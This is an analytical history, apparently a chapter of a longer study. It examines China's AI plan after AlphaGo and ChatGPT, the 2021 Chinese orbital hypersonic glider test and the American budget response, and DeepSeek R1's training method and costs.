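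Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, made a similar objection as a member of a Defense Science Board panel that reviewed Strategic Computing in 1984. He doubted that AI was ready for the tasks in the plan and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on them. He recommended more powerful microcomputers instead, which he thought the market was already developing well. Within a decade, machines of that kind were running ICOT's software faster than the processors ICOT had built for it.

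## China's response to AlphaGo and ChatGPT, 2016 to 2023

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 world titles, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014, built the program. No government had commissioned it, but many people in China took it as evidence that the United States led in AI.

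### What the matches proved

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround the other's stones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the number of possible positions at 10 to the power of 170, more than there are atoms in the universe. Chess programs had won by searching through huge numbers of moves, but in Go this approach had produced only amateur-level play. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. One proposed moves, and the other estimated who would win from a given position. They learned from thousands of expert games and then from games that AlphaGo played against versions of itself.

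Many experts had thought a program that could beat a Go champion was still ten years away. AlphaGo showed that a computer could learn a kind of judgment that nobody had managed to write down as rules. The expert systems of the 1980s had failed because they needed such rules. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, classed AlphaGo as "narrow AI", built for a single task, but expected its techniques to spread.

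DeepMind's lead in Go itself was short. The company had described its method in *Nature* before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In March 2017 a program from the Chinese company Tencent won a leading computer Go tournament in Tokyo, which AlphaGo did not enter.

### A large audience and a blackout

Kai-Fu Lee wrote in an excerpt from *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol, and that the country caught "artificial-intelligence fever" overnight. The audience figure is probably too high, since DeepMind claims just over 200 million viewers worldwide, and McDonald (2017) reported in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* that Google's figure for China was 60 million.

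Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 right after AlphaGo's victory. In April 2016, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match implied for command decisions. Kania observes that the Chinese armed forces usually draw lessons from other countries' wars but in this case drew them from a game.

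When AlphaGo played Ke Jie in China, censors blocked Google's online broadcast. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) describes a leaked directive that banned live coverage in any form. Accounts of the other coverage differ. McDonald found no television reports and only brief articles, none of which mentioned Google, while a Reuters story in Fortune (2017) described wide reporting by local outlets and on social media. Officials never gave a reason for the restrictions. Ding suggests that the government wanted to protect national pride. It may instead have objected to Google, which had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking.

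The blackout also makes it unlikely that the government was responding to public alarm. After Sputnik, senators and newspapers pushed Eisenhower into programs he did not want. Chinese leaders could black out the second match and still act on what they had learned from the first.

### The plan of July 2017

On July 20, 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), and the dollar conversions are Ding's.

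| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan |

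A market research firm expected China's AI industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target required tenfold growth in three years. But the line between core AI and related industries is unclear, as Ding points out. Officials could come closer to the targets by reclassifying companies, so the output figures are a poor test of whether the plan worked.

In its plan, the State Council openly acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. The plan is less clear about remedies. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo et al., 2017), Rogier Creemers called it "not a moonshot" but a long wish list, with little explanation of how China would achieve any of it except by spending money.

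China's AI plan got a stronger start than some earlier national technology drives. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, write that drives for the "internet of things" in 2008 and "big data" in 2013 seemed to peter out. Within months of the AI plan's release, the science ministry was running an office that coordinated at least fifteen agencies. Four companies each received a field to develop: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. As many as 19 cities and provinces may have been working on their own AI policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy.

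### Did AlphaGo cause the plan?

Kai-Fu Lee made the best-known case that AlphaGo prompted China's AI plan. He calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" for AI and notes that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat. Lee also ran a venture capital fund that invested in AI companies, so he gained if people believed that China had mobilized. A 2018 Star Tribune review of his book dated the Sputnik moment to a single day, May 27, 2017.

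| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Baidu opens an institute for deep learning |
| 2015 | Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, proposes a state-funded "China Brain" project |
| July 2015 | The State Council includes AI in its "Internet Plus" plan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | Leaders approve the drafting of a new national AI plan |
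| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI joins a list of fifteen national science "megaprojects" |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 8, 2017 | The State Council completes the plan |

The match against Ke Jie cannot have started the plan. Central authorities had approved the drafting ten months earlier, according to Kania's later article in The Diplomat, *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), and the State Council completed the text six weeks after the match. The drafters also built on earlier research led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Pan co-wrote *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which dates the plan from 2015 to 2030. This is weak evidence that the people involved saw it as starting before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

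The match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate, because it came four months before the approval. Most of the direct evidence comes from two professors who had advised the government and told the New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role. Quartz and Ding both rely on that report. Ding writes that the match made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. Kania writes more cautiously that it appears to have prompted the decision "in part".

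Some evidence suggests that AlphaGo's victory did not immediately change the Chinese government's thinking on AI. The three-year plan of May 2016 came only two months after the match, and CSET's translation of the *Internet+ Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows that it was written to carry out the State Council's 2015 policy. The fifteen megaprojects that the government announced in the summer of 2016 did not include one for AI. The government added one the following February, after the American reports came out. Those reports also set off a large rise in Baidu searches for AI, and some analysts see similarities between them and the Chinese plan. The omission of AI from the original megaproject list is not conclusive, because the list may have been nearly final when AlphaGo won.

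Others had their own reasons to want a plan. Creemers and colleagues describe the science ministry as a declining body that used AI to stay relevant. Robin Li had asked for large state investment in 2015, and the final plan resembled his proposal.

AlphaGo probably led the government to adopt the plan sooner and give it higher priority. It gave Baidu, the engineering academy and the ministries a chance to advance ideas they already had. Sputnik did much the same for the American education act, so the comparison with Sputnik is more accurate than the claim that AlphaGo caused the plan.

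### ChatGPT and the share rally

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. No Chinese company had a comparable product on the market, although the plan's first target had been for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020.

Investors bought Chinese AI shares in early 2023 amid excitement about ChatGPT. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Buzz Drives Buying Frenzy in China’s AI-Related Stocks* (2023) reported that Hanwang Technology had gained more than 40 percent since the start of the year, compared with 7 percent for the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Even if Hanwang's shares usually moved twice as much as the market, the market's rise would explain only 14 percentage points of that gain. By February 8, Hanwang was up as much as 129 percent for the year and Beijing Haitian Ruisheng 217 percent, according to Kitco's *Chinese state media, AI companies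 warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023).

The companies tried to slow the rally in their shares. CloudWalk, whose shares had more than doubled in seven trading days, announced that its losses had grown in 2022, that it had never worked with OpenAI and that it had earned nothing from ChatGPT-related products (Gulf Today, *ChatGPT mania pumps up Chinese AI technology stocks*, 2023). When the Shanghai stock exchange questioned CloudWalk and Haitian Ruisheng, both replied that their business had no connection with ChatGPT (Caixin, *Shanghai Bourse Probes AI Firms’ Stock Surge on Chatbot Fervor*, 2023).

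Haitian Ruisheng's shares traded at more than 240 times its earnings. BusinessLive's *ChatGPT mania gives a fillip to Chinese AI stocks* (2023) quotes a small investor who did not think China could build technology like ChatGPT soon, but was buying shares "to make some quick money". If many buyers thought as he did, the prices are weak evidence of what investors believed Chinese companies could do.

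State media also issued warnings. In a front-page editorial on February 9, the Securities Times compared the rally to earlier crazes for virtual reality and anti-virus clothing. AI shares fell that day, but the editorial may not have been the only cause, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, had just lost $100 billion in market value after its own chatbot gave inaccurate information.

The rally resumed. Shares linked to ChatGPT rose by more than 50 percent on average between January 31 and April 6, and trading in them grew from 16 billion to 85 billion yuan, according to *ChatGPT bubble seems to be bursting* (Zhang Zhouxiang, 2023).

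On April 10 the Economic Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that the sector had "signs of a valuation bubble" and called for stricter supervision, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China AI Stocks Sink on Call for Beijing to Rein In Bubble*. Shares in iFlytek and the security company 360 fell by the daily limit of 10 percent. Such limits are a problem for event studies because they delay any further fall until the next day. An AI share index then had its worst week since November, according to Caixin's *China AI Stocks Frenzy Loses Steam as Earnings Doubts Creep In* (2023). Even so, *China AI Stocks Tumble in Shanghai, Shenzhen on Bubble Warning* (Zhang Yushuo, 2023) put iFlytek's gain since February 1 at 45 percent and 360's at 139 percent.

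### Promotion and restriction together

Chinese technology companies hurried to build language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and SenseTime and Alibaba followed on April 10 and 11. Research institutes under the science ministry counted 79 large language models launched by Chinese organizations from 2020 to May 2023.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI the same day Alibaba presented its model. Fortune (2023) described the government as only starting to work out how to regulate the industry. Later that month the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called in a single sentence for developing general-purpose AI and guarding against its risks.

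The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, check users' identities, and retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July 2023, and it took effect on August 15. It required companies only to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their data, and it dropped the identity checks and the three-month deadline. It also exempted research and any system not offered to the Chinese public.

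The government kept political control by requiring generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and requiring services able to influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, five and a half months after presenting it and nine months after ChatGPT's release. Some of that delay would have happened even without the rules, because the early Chinese models were weaker than ChatGPT.

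Chinese officials wanted domestic companies to catch up, and they wanted to control what chatbots told the public. These aims conflicted only in part. Officials could pursue both by regulating public services and exempting research, although this slowed releases. The exemption mattered more for catching up than release speed did, because a laboratory can improve a model for months before anyone outside uses it.

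### How much credit the state deserves

In early 2018, Ding offered a rough first estimate that China had about half of America's AI capability. His index combined hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and put China at 17 percent of the world total and the United States at 33 percent. China trailed the United States in all of these except data.

By the time DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026, the gap between American and Chinese models was much smaller. American Affairs considers DeepSeek's technical advances overstated but still treats the United States and China as the only countries able to compete at the frontier. With its open-weight models, China arguably met the plan's 2025 goal of leading the world in some areas.

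The plan probably played a limited part in this. Its research priorities included "swarm intelligence", brain-inspired computing and systems that combine people and machines. Natural language understanding was one item on a very long list, and the plan did not single out the large language models that later mattered most. Chinese companies were still unprepared when ChatGPT came out five years later.

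DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, and neither was among the companies the government chose in 2017. Alibaba was among them and became a leading model developer, although its official field was smart cities. Triolo and Goodrich argued in 2018 that the state was taking advantage of a surge in private investment that had already begun, and later events mostly support their view.

The plan is more likely to have had an effect through education. It called for AI degrees at Chinese universities, and students who entered the first programs in 2018 or 2019 graduated just as companies began hiring for language models. But Chinese companies had been recruiting researchers abroad for years. Baidu opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014, and Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate in the United States. No one has measured how many of the people who built the later models were trained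 because of the plan.

The state had invested earlier and more heavily in chips, where China stayed furthest behind. A national fund for the industry, launched in 2014, had raised more than $20 billion by the time of Ding's study. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to build an AI chip twenty times better than Nvidia's M40 by 2021. Nvidia had released the M40 in 2015 and replaced it several times before the deadline. Japan's Fifth Generation project had also faced competing hardware that improved while the project was under way.

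This comparison is somewhat unfair to the planners, because advanced chips are harder to copy than software and the United States was working against their plans. On October 7, 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, Washington imposed export controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls limited the computing power that Chinese companies could buy, which gave them a reason to use it more efficiently. They also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Companies had stockpiled chips before the controls began and could still buy weaker versions for another year, so the effect of the controls is hard to judge even from the models of early 2025.

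## China's orbital hypersonic test, 2021

On July 27, 2021, according to American officials, China launched a rocket that carried a glider into low orbit. The glider circled the Earth, dropped back into the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and came down in China, a little over 20 miles from its target. China did not announce the flight, and the public did not learn of it for eleven weeks.

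### How the test became known

China conducted a second test on August 13, but few details are public. In September, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall warned that China might gain "the potential for global strikes, strikes from space" and mentioned a 1960s Soviet weapon that traveled partway around the Earth in orbit. In *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*, Bugos (2021) writes that Kendall seemed to hint at China's tests. Kendall denied this in October, saying he had meant only that such weapons were feasible.

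The Financial Times broke the story on Saturday, October 16, and at first dated the flight to August. Three of its sources said the missile missed its target by 20 miles, according to The Times of Israel's *China secretly tests earth-circling, nuclear-capable hypersonic missile*. On Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian called the flight "a routine test of a space vehicle" and said it was meant to show that the craft could be reused. Caixin's *China Rebuts Report It Tested Nuclear-Capable Hypersonic Missile* (2021) quotes him as saying that reuse would make space travel cheaper.

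China was also developing reusable spacecraft at the time, so Zhao may have been describing a different flight. A reusable spacecraft has to survive re-entry and steer to a landing, which takes much of the same technology as a glide weapon. But the vehicle American officials described did not land. General John Hyten, then the US military's second-ranking officer, said it "impacted a target in China". When asked whether it had hit the target, he replied "Close enough", according to CBS News' *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic*. Twenty miles is a large miss even for a nuclear weapon, but the glider had survived the heat of re-entry, which is the harder problem.

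Hyten's superior, General Mark Milley, gave the first official American confirmation of the test on October 27. He said he did not know if it was "quite a 'Sputnik moment'", but it was "very close to that" (Janes' *China tests hypersonic weapon, US JCS chairman confirms*). The Pentagon's spokesman refused to confirm the test that same day, according to DW's *US general confirms China's advances in hypersonic race* (2021). In November, the Financial Times reported that a Chinese glider had fired a projectile in mid-flight over the South China Sea. The Standard's *China fires hypersonic missile only country to possess such technology* reports that some experts thought the projectile was an air-to-air missile, and others a device to confuse missile defenses.

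China has published no flight data, so nearly everything outsiders know about the test comes from American officials, who had seen secret intelligence but also had budgets to defend.

Accounts also differ on who was surprised. The Financial Times reported that the test had caught American intelligence officials off guard. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, said he was "not surprised at reports like this" and expected another report within a month. He had reason to expect more, because outside analysts had recently found at least 250 new missile silos under construction in China. China had also displayed a shorter-range glide missile, the DF-17, at a parade in 2019. American officials knew that China could build gliders, but at least some did not expect it to put one into orbit so soon.

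### Three ways to reach a target

The engines of an ordinary ICBM burn for only a few minutes. The warhead then coasts on an arc that usually rises more than 600 miles above the Earth. Once radar operators have tracked part of the arc, they can calculate the rest. Crews can also fire the missile on a lower path, known as a depressed trajectory, which is shorter and gets the warhead to its target sooner.

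A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on the same kind of rocket as an ICBM warhead, but re-enters the atmosphere early and glides most of the way. "Hypersonic" means at least five times the speed of sound, or about a mile a second. ICBM warheads are hypersonic too, so the glider's advantage is its ability to turn. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated an intercontinental glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. The simulated glider began its glide ten minutes after launch and about 1,900 miles downrange, at an altitude of 30 miles and a speed of 13,600 miles an hour.

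From then on, the air slows it down. Some of gravity's pull goes into bending the glider's path around the curve of the Earth, and the glider's lift has to balance the rest:

lift needed per kilogram = g − v²/r

Here g is the pull of gravity, v is the glider's speed and r is its distance from the center of the Earth. At orbital speed the two terms are equal, so a satellite needs no lift. At 6 kilometers a second (13,400 miles an hour), v²/r is about 5.6 and g is about 9.7, so lift has to support 42 percent of the glider's weight. Tracy and Wright's glider gets 2.6 units of lift for each unit of drag, so drag slows it by about 1.6 meters a second every second. At half that speed, lift has to support 86 percent of the weight and the glider slows twice as fast. In the simulation it loses half its speed over the first 3,700 miles. Turning slows it further, because a glider turns by rolling to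 one side, which leaves less lift to hold it up.

In a fractional orbital bombardment system, a rocket brings the weapon to orbital speed, and the weapon brakes and falls out of orbit before completing a full circle of the Earth. China's glider apparently did complete the circle, since it started and finished in China, but it would not need to in an attack. An ICBM fired from China at the United States crosses the Arctic, where American early-warning radars are concentrated. An orbital weapon can instead take the longer route over Antarctica, which takes about an hour, roughly twice as long as an ICBM's flight. It also takes more energy to launch each pound of warhead.

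The Soviet Union developed such a system in the 1960s, kept it in service through the 1970s and retired it in the early 1980s. Its warheads simply fell from orbit. China added a glider that can steer after it leaves orbit, so a defender who has tracked the orbit still cannot be sure where the weapon will come down.

Joshua Pollack, an expert on nuclear proliferation, called the technology "old hat for the United States" in Axios' *Top general*. Other experts in the article compared it to the Space Shuttle, which the United States developed in the 1970s and which also glided down from orbit. These are fair judgments of who did what first, but the shuttle was not a weapon that anyone had to defend against.

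### Would Americans get less warning?

On an alarming reading, the test showed a way around American warning systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports experts' view that an approach over the South Pole would avoid the sensors that watch the north and leave less warning of a strike. A glider also flies low enough for the curve of the Earth to hide it from ground radar until it is within a few hundred miles. Defenders might then get only one chance to shoot at it, according to the same agency's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025).

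Hyten concluded from the test and the new silos that China might one day be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack. "They look like a first-use weapon," he said.

But the United States has not relied on radar alone since the 1970s. Its satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch anywhere in the world, whichever direction the rocket takes. Gliders are also hot. Tracy and Wright calculated that their skin reaches about 1,900 to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, while a ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually below 80 degrees. They estimated that even the older American satellites could detect a glider that began at 13,400 miles an hour for its first 19 minutes, or about three-quarters of its range. Newer satellites could detect it almost to the end. By the time the glider became too dim for them, it would be moving so slowly that it could reach only an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

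The simulation also contradicts a common claim about the glider's speed. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived a little sooner than a ballistic missile on the usual high arc, but later than the same missile on a depressed trajectory. A country that wanted to cut American warning time could therefore already have done so by firing an ordinary ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory.

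Michael Griffin, who ran the Pentagon's research until 2020, had said that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American satellites normally track. This is compatible with Tracy and Wright's figures, because the satellites' usual targets are rocket flames, which are far brighter than any glider. The disagreement is about whether the satellites can track a glider precisely enough to guide an interceptor, which is harder than spotting it. Tracy and Wright thought this was probably feasible, but the performance of the newest satellites is secret, so they used published figures for a hypothetical system of the same type. They also assumed a satellite directly overhead. Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized missile programs, but anyone can check the equations and assumptions.

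The simulations did not include an orbital glider, and their results address only part of the concern about one. A weapon released from orbit starts its glide faster, so it would be hotter and easier to see. But a single launch could pass for a routine one, because China sends dozens of satellites into space each year. A volley of fifty rockets would look like an attack, so the orbital route offers surprise mainly for a small strike, for example on command posts or on the radars themselves.

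### Did deterrence change?

Skeptics reply that the United States could not have stopped a large Chinese missile attack before July 2021 either. It had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, and had built them with North Korea in mind. If China filled only a fifth of its new silos, the missiles in them would outnumber the interceptors, so some would get through even if every interceptor hit. The threat of retaliation protects Americans from such an attack, and much of that retaliation would come from submarines that an enemy cannot find and a Chinese glider does not threaten.

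Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the test was "almost certainly" a response to fears of a breakthrough in American missile defense. On this view, an orbital glider would keep Chinese retaliation credible even if the United States built defenses that could stop most of China's ICBMs. Hyten and Panda disagreed about the system's purpose, and no flight test can show which of them was right.

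A study of American weapons helps explain why China might want gliders. The Congressional Budget Office's 2023 report *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* compared the non-nuclear hypersonic missiles the US military was developing with ballistic missiles whose warheads can maneuver near the target. It found that the hypersonic missiles would probably be no better at getting through defenses unless the enemy had very effective ones against missiles in mid-course, high above the atmosphere, which no potential American adversary had. 300 hypersonic missiles would cost $17.9 billion to buy and maintain for 20 years, compared with $13.4 billion for the ballistic missiles. Much of the difference comes from protecting electronics from heat of up to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

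The United States has mid-course defenses and wants better ones, so the one condition under which the Budget Office thought gliders worth their extra cost applies more to China than to the United States. But Wright and Tracy found in a 2023 follow-up that a glider that slows down too much becomes vulnerable to existing interceptors.

Deterrence between the United States and China probably changed little in 2021. The serious remaining worry is that, in a crisis, American leaders would have a reason to act early on uncertain warnings if they believed a few weapons from the south could kill them before they gave any orders. This danger depends as much on their beliefs as on what the glider can do, so exaggerated accounts of hypersonic weapons make it worse.

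### What happened to the budget

The figures below for the Pentagon's hypersonic budget requests come from Congressional Research Service reports, except the one for fiscal 2020, which comes from Janes. The American fiscal year starts in October, and the Pentagon usually submits its request the preceding spring, so the request for fiscal 2023 was the first after the test.

| Fiscal year | Hypersonic weapons research | Change | Defense against hypersonic weapons |
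|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.6 billion | | |
| 2021 | $3.2 billion | +23% | |
| 2022 | $3.8 billion | +19% | $247.9 million |
| 2023 | $4.7 billion | +24% | $225.5 million |
| 2024 | Not published | | $190.6 million |
| 2025 | $6.9 billion | +47% in two years | $182.3 million |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | −43% | $200.6 million |

The Pentagon requested the increase to $3.8 billion on May 28, 2021, two months before the flight, so it cannot have been a reaction to the test. The Congressional Research Service (2021) published the figure in August. The request accelerated plans from the Trump administration and included two new hypersonic cruise missiles (Bugos, 2021, *Biden to Speed Development of Hypersonic Weapons*). Congress had ordered faster work on hypersonic weapons even earlier, in the defense act for fiscal 2019 (Sayler, 2024, *Hypersonic Weapons*).

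The increase to $4.7 billion in the fiscal 2023 request (Congressional Research Service, 2022) was mostly in line with the earlier trend. Requests had grown by about 21 percent a year over the two years before the test. At that pace the fiscal 2023 request would have been $4.6 billion, so about $100 million might be due to the test. The same trend gives $6.7 billion for fiscal 2025, compared with an actual request of $6.9 billion. Growth of 21 percent a year is hard to sustain, and the test may have helped prolong it. But the totals show no increase that stands out like the extra $2 billion of 1958.

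The drop to $3.9 billion in fiscal 2026 is misleading too. The Pentagon requested slightly more for the three largest research programs that year, $2.11 billion, up from $1.96 billion. The drop must have come from smaller projects or from a change in what the Pentagon counted.

The most surprising change is in the last column. The Missile Defense Agency's requests for defense against hypersonic weapons fell by 26 percent in the three years after China tested a weapon that seemed designed to get past American defenses. The column leaves out some related spending, such as money for tracking satellites. Still, nearly all the growth was in offensive missiles, which cannot detect or intercept a glider. These are also a different kind of weapon from the one China tested, since they carry no nuclear warheads and the Pentagon wants them mainly for destroying air defenses and missile launchers at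 long range in regional wars. A non-nuclear glider is harder to build because it has to be far more accurate.

Tracy and Wright suggest that military organizations try to match any class of weapon that a rival has, whether or not they need it. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about flight times, but Bugos (2021), in *U.S. Hypersonic Capabilities Advance*, reported that senior officials were also questioning the purpose and cost of the American programs while the test was in the news.

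Nobody seems to have published an event study of defense shares around the Financial Times report. One would be hard to interpret because the story broke on a weekend and the large contractors announced their quarterly results over the following two weeks. Hypersonic programs took only about 3 percent of the Pentagon's research budget in fiscal 2021, so even doubling their funding would have mattered little to companies that also sell fighter jets and submarines.

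### Hyten's complaint and the missiles that followed

Hyten thought the Pentagon was reacting too weakly. He told CBS News that Sputnik had created a sense of urgency in the United States and that the July test had not, though it "probably should". He said that China had carried out hundreds of hypersonic tests in five years while the United States had carried out nine. He did not explain what counted as a test, and the Chinese number may include small experiments that the American one leaves out. The budget trend does support his claim that the test had not created a sense of urgency. It is less clear whether more urgency would have helped, because the American programs lacked working missiles more than they lacked money.

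The main American project is a missile that the Army and Navy share. It failed its first full test in June 2022. The services called off two more attempts in 2023 after problems in pre-launch checks, and first succeeded in June 2024. The Air Force's glide missile, ARRW, failed three times in a row before succeeding three times in 2022. After another failure in March 2023, the Air Force said it was more committed to a hypersonic cruise missile, but it later asked for $387 million to buy ARRWs in fiscal 2026.

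The Army's version of the shared missile, Dark Eagle, was due in 2023. At the end of November 2026, the general in charge of the program announced that the first battery was "fully fielded", according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. A battery has four launchers and can fire eight missiles at a time. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had warned in March that it would not have enough data to judge the missile's effectiveness in combat until early 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). The Army plans two more batteries by fiscal 2028, according to DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*. The Navy has installed launch tubes on the destroyer Zumwalt, the first ship due to carry its version.

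Spending is rising again. The Pentagon gave no total for fiscal 2027, but figures in *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* (Liang, 2026) imply that funding for the four main programs would rise from about $3.1 billion to $4.8 billion. The Army's plans warrant caution because they list 4,500 missiles by 2031 for $10.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. At the current price of around $39 million each, the same money would buy about 260.

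China has put the DF-17 into service and developed a hypersonic anti-ship missile that bombers can launch. The orbital glider has made less visible progress. Almost five years after the flight, the Congressional Research Service still said only that China had reportedly tested the glider.

### Missile defense in 2026

The American project most directly aimed at gliders is the Glide Phase Interceptor, which the United States is developing with Japan. A legal deadline alone did not speed it up. In 2023 the Missile Defense Agency planned to have the interceptor by fiscal 2034. Congress then ordered a first version by the end of 2029, but the agency's next budget delayed it to 2035. A 2025 law added $247 million to bring delivery forward to 2032. In April 2026 the agency gave the contractor, Northrop Grumman, another $475 million, after funding cuts the year before had caused a delay of about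 three years (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Boosts Funds for Hypersonic Interceptor to $1.3 Billion* (2026)). The agency's director told Congress that this money had reversed the delay (South's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor Program Back on Track* (2026)).

The agency designed the interceptor to launch from ships and protect a region such as the western Pacific. It would be of little use against a weapon that reached the American mainland from the south. Existing ground-based interceptors could probably be adapted to defend individual sites on the mainland, but the physicist James Acton has argued that covering the whole country with them would be unaffordable.

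President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system in January 2025, now known as Golden Dome, to defend the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. His order came more than three years after the Chinese test and covered attacks from several countries, so the test was at most one reason for it. The most ambitious part, described in Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, is a fleet of possibly thousands of orbiting interceptors that does not yet exist. The first phase has the narrower aim of deterring a limited attack by a rogue state and a strike intended to kill the country's leaders, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. An orbital glider would be most useful for a strike on the leaders.

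## DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming for about a twenty-seventh of the price. A week later, Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company. Investors were reacting largely to a claim of cheap training that DeepSeek had published a month earlier.

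### How R1 worked

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general-purpose language model it had released in December.

V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). In most layers, a router scores 256 small networks, called experts, for each token and activates the eight with the highest scores. One more expert is always active. A conventional model of the same size would need about eighteen times as much arithmetic per token. V3 needs just as much memory as that model, because all 671 billion parameters must be loaded onto the chips.

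DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method. The model produces 16 answers to a mathematics or programming question, and a program checks each one against the known solution or runs the code. It then compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

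If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The group comparison saves a lot of computing because an older method needed a second model, usually about as large as the first, to judge the answers.

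An experimental version called R1-Zero learned to reason from this process alone. Its score on the AIME, an American high school math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. During training, its answers grew longer and it corrected itself more often. But its answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training.

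| Test | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek ran the R1 tests itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble accessing o1 from China. Outside evidence soon came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. By January 24, R1 was tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model, after the site adjusted for writing style. R1 was clearly weaker at recalling facts.

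DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. The gap in prices was probably larger than the gap in costs, since OpenAI could charge a high margin while it had no close competitor. R1 was also open-weight, so other companies could host it and undercut DeepSeek if DeepSeek raised its price.

### What the $5.576 million covered

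In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost from the hours it had used H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, assuming that each rented for $2 an hour. It published the cost of turning V3 into R1 only in September 2025, in a later version of the R1 paper.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training of V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
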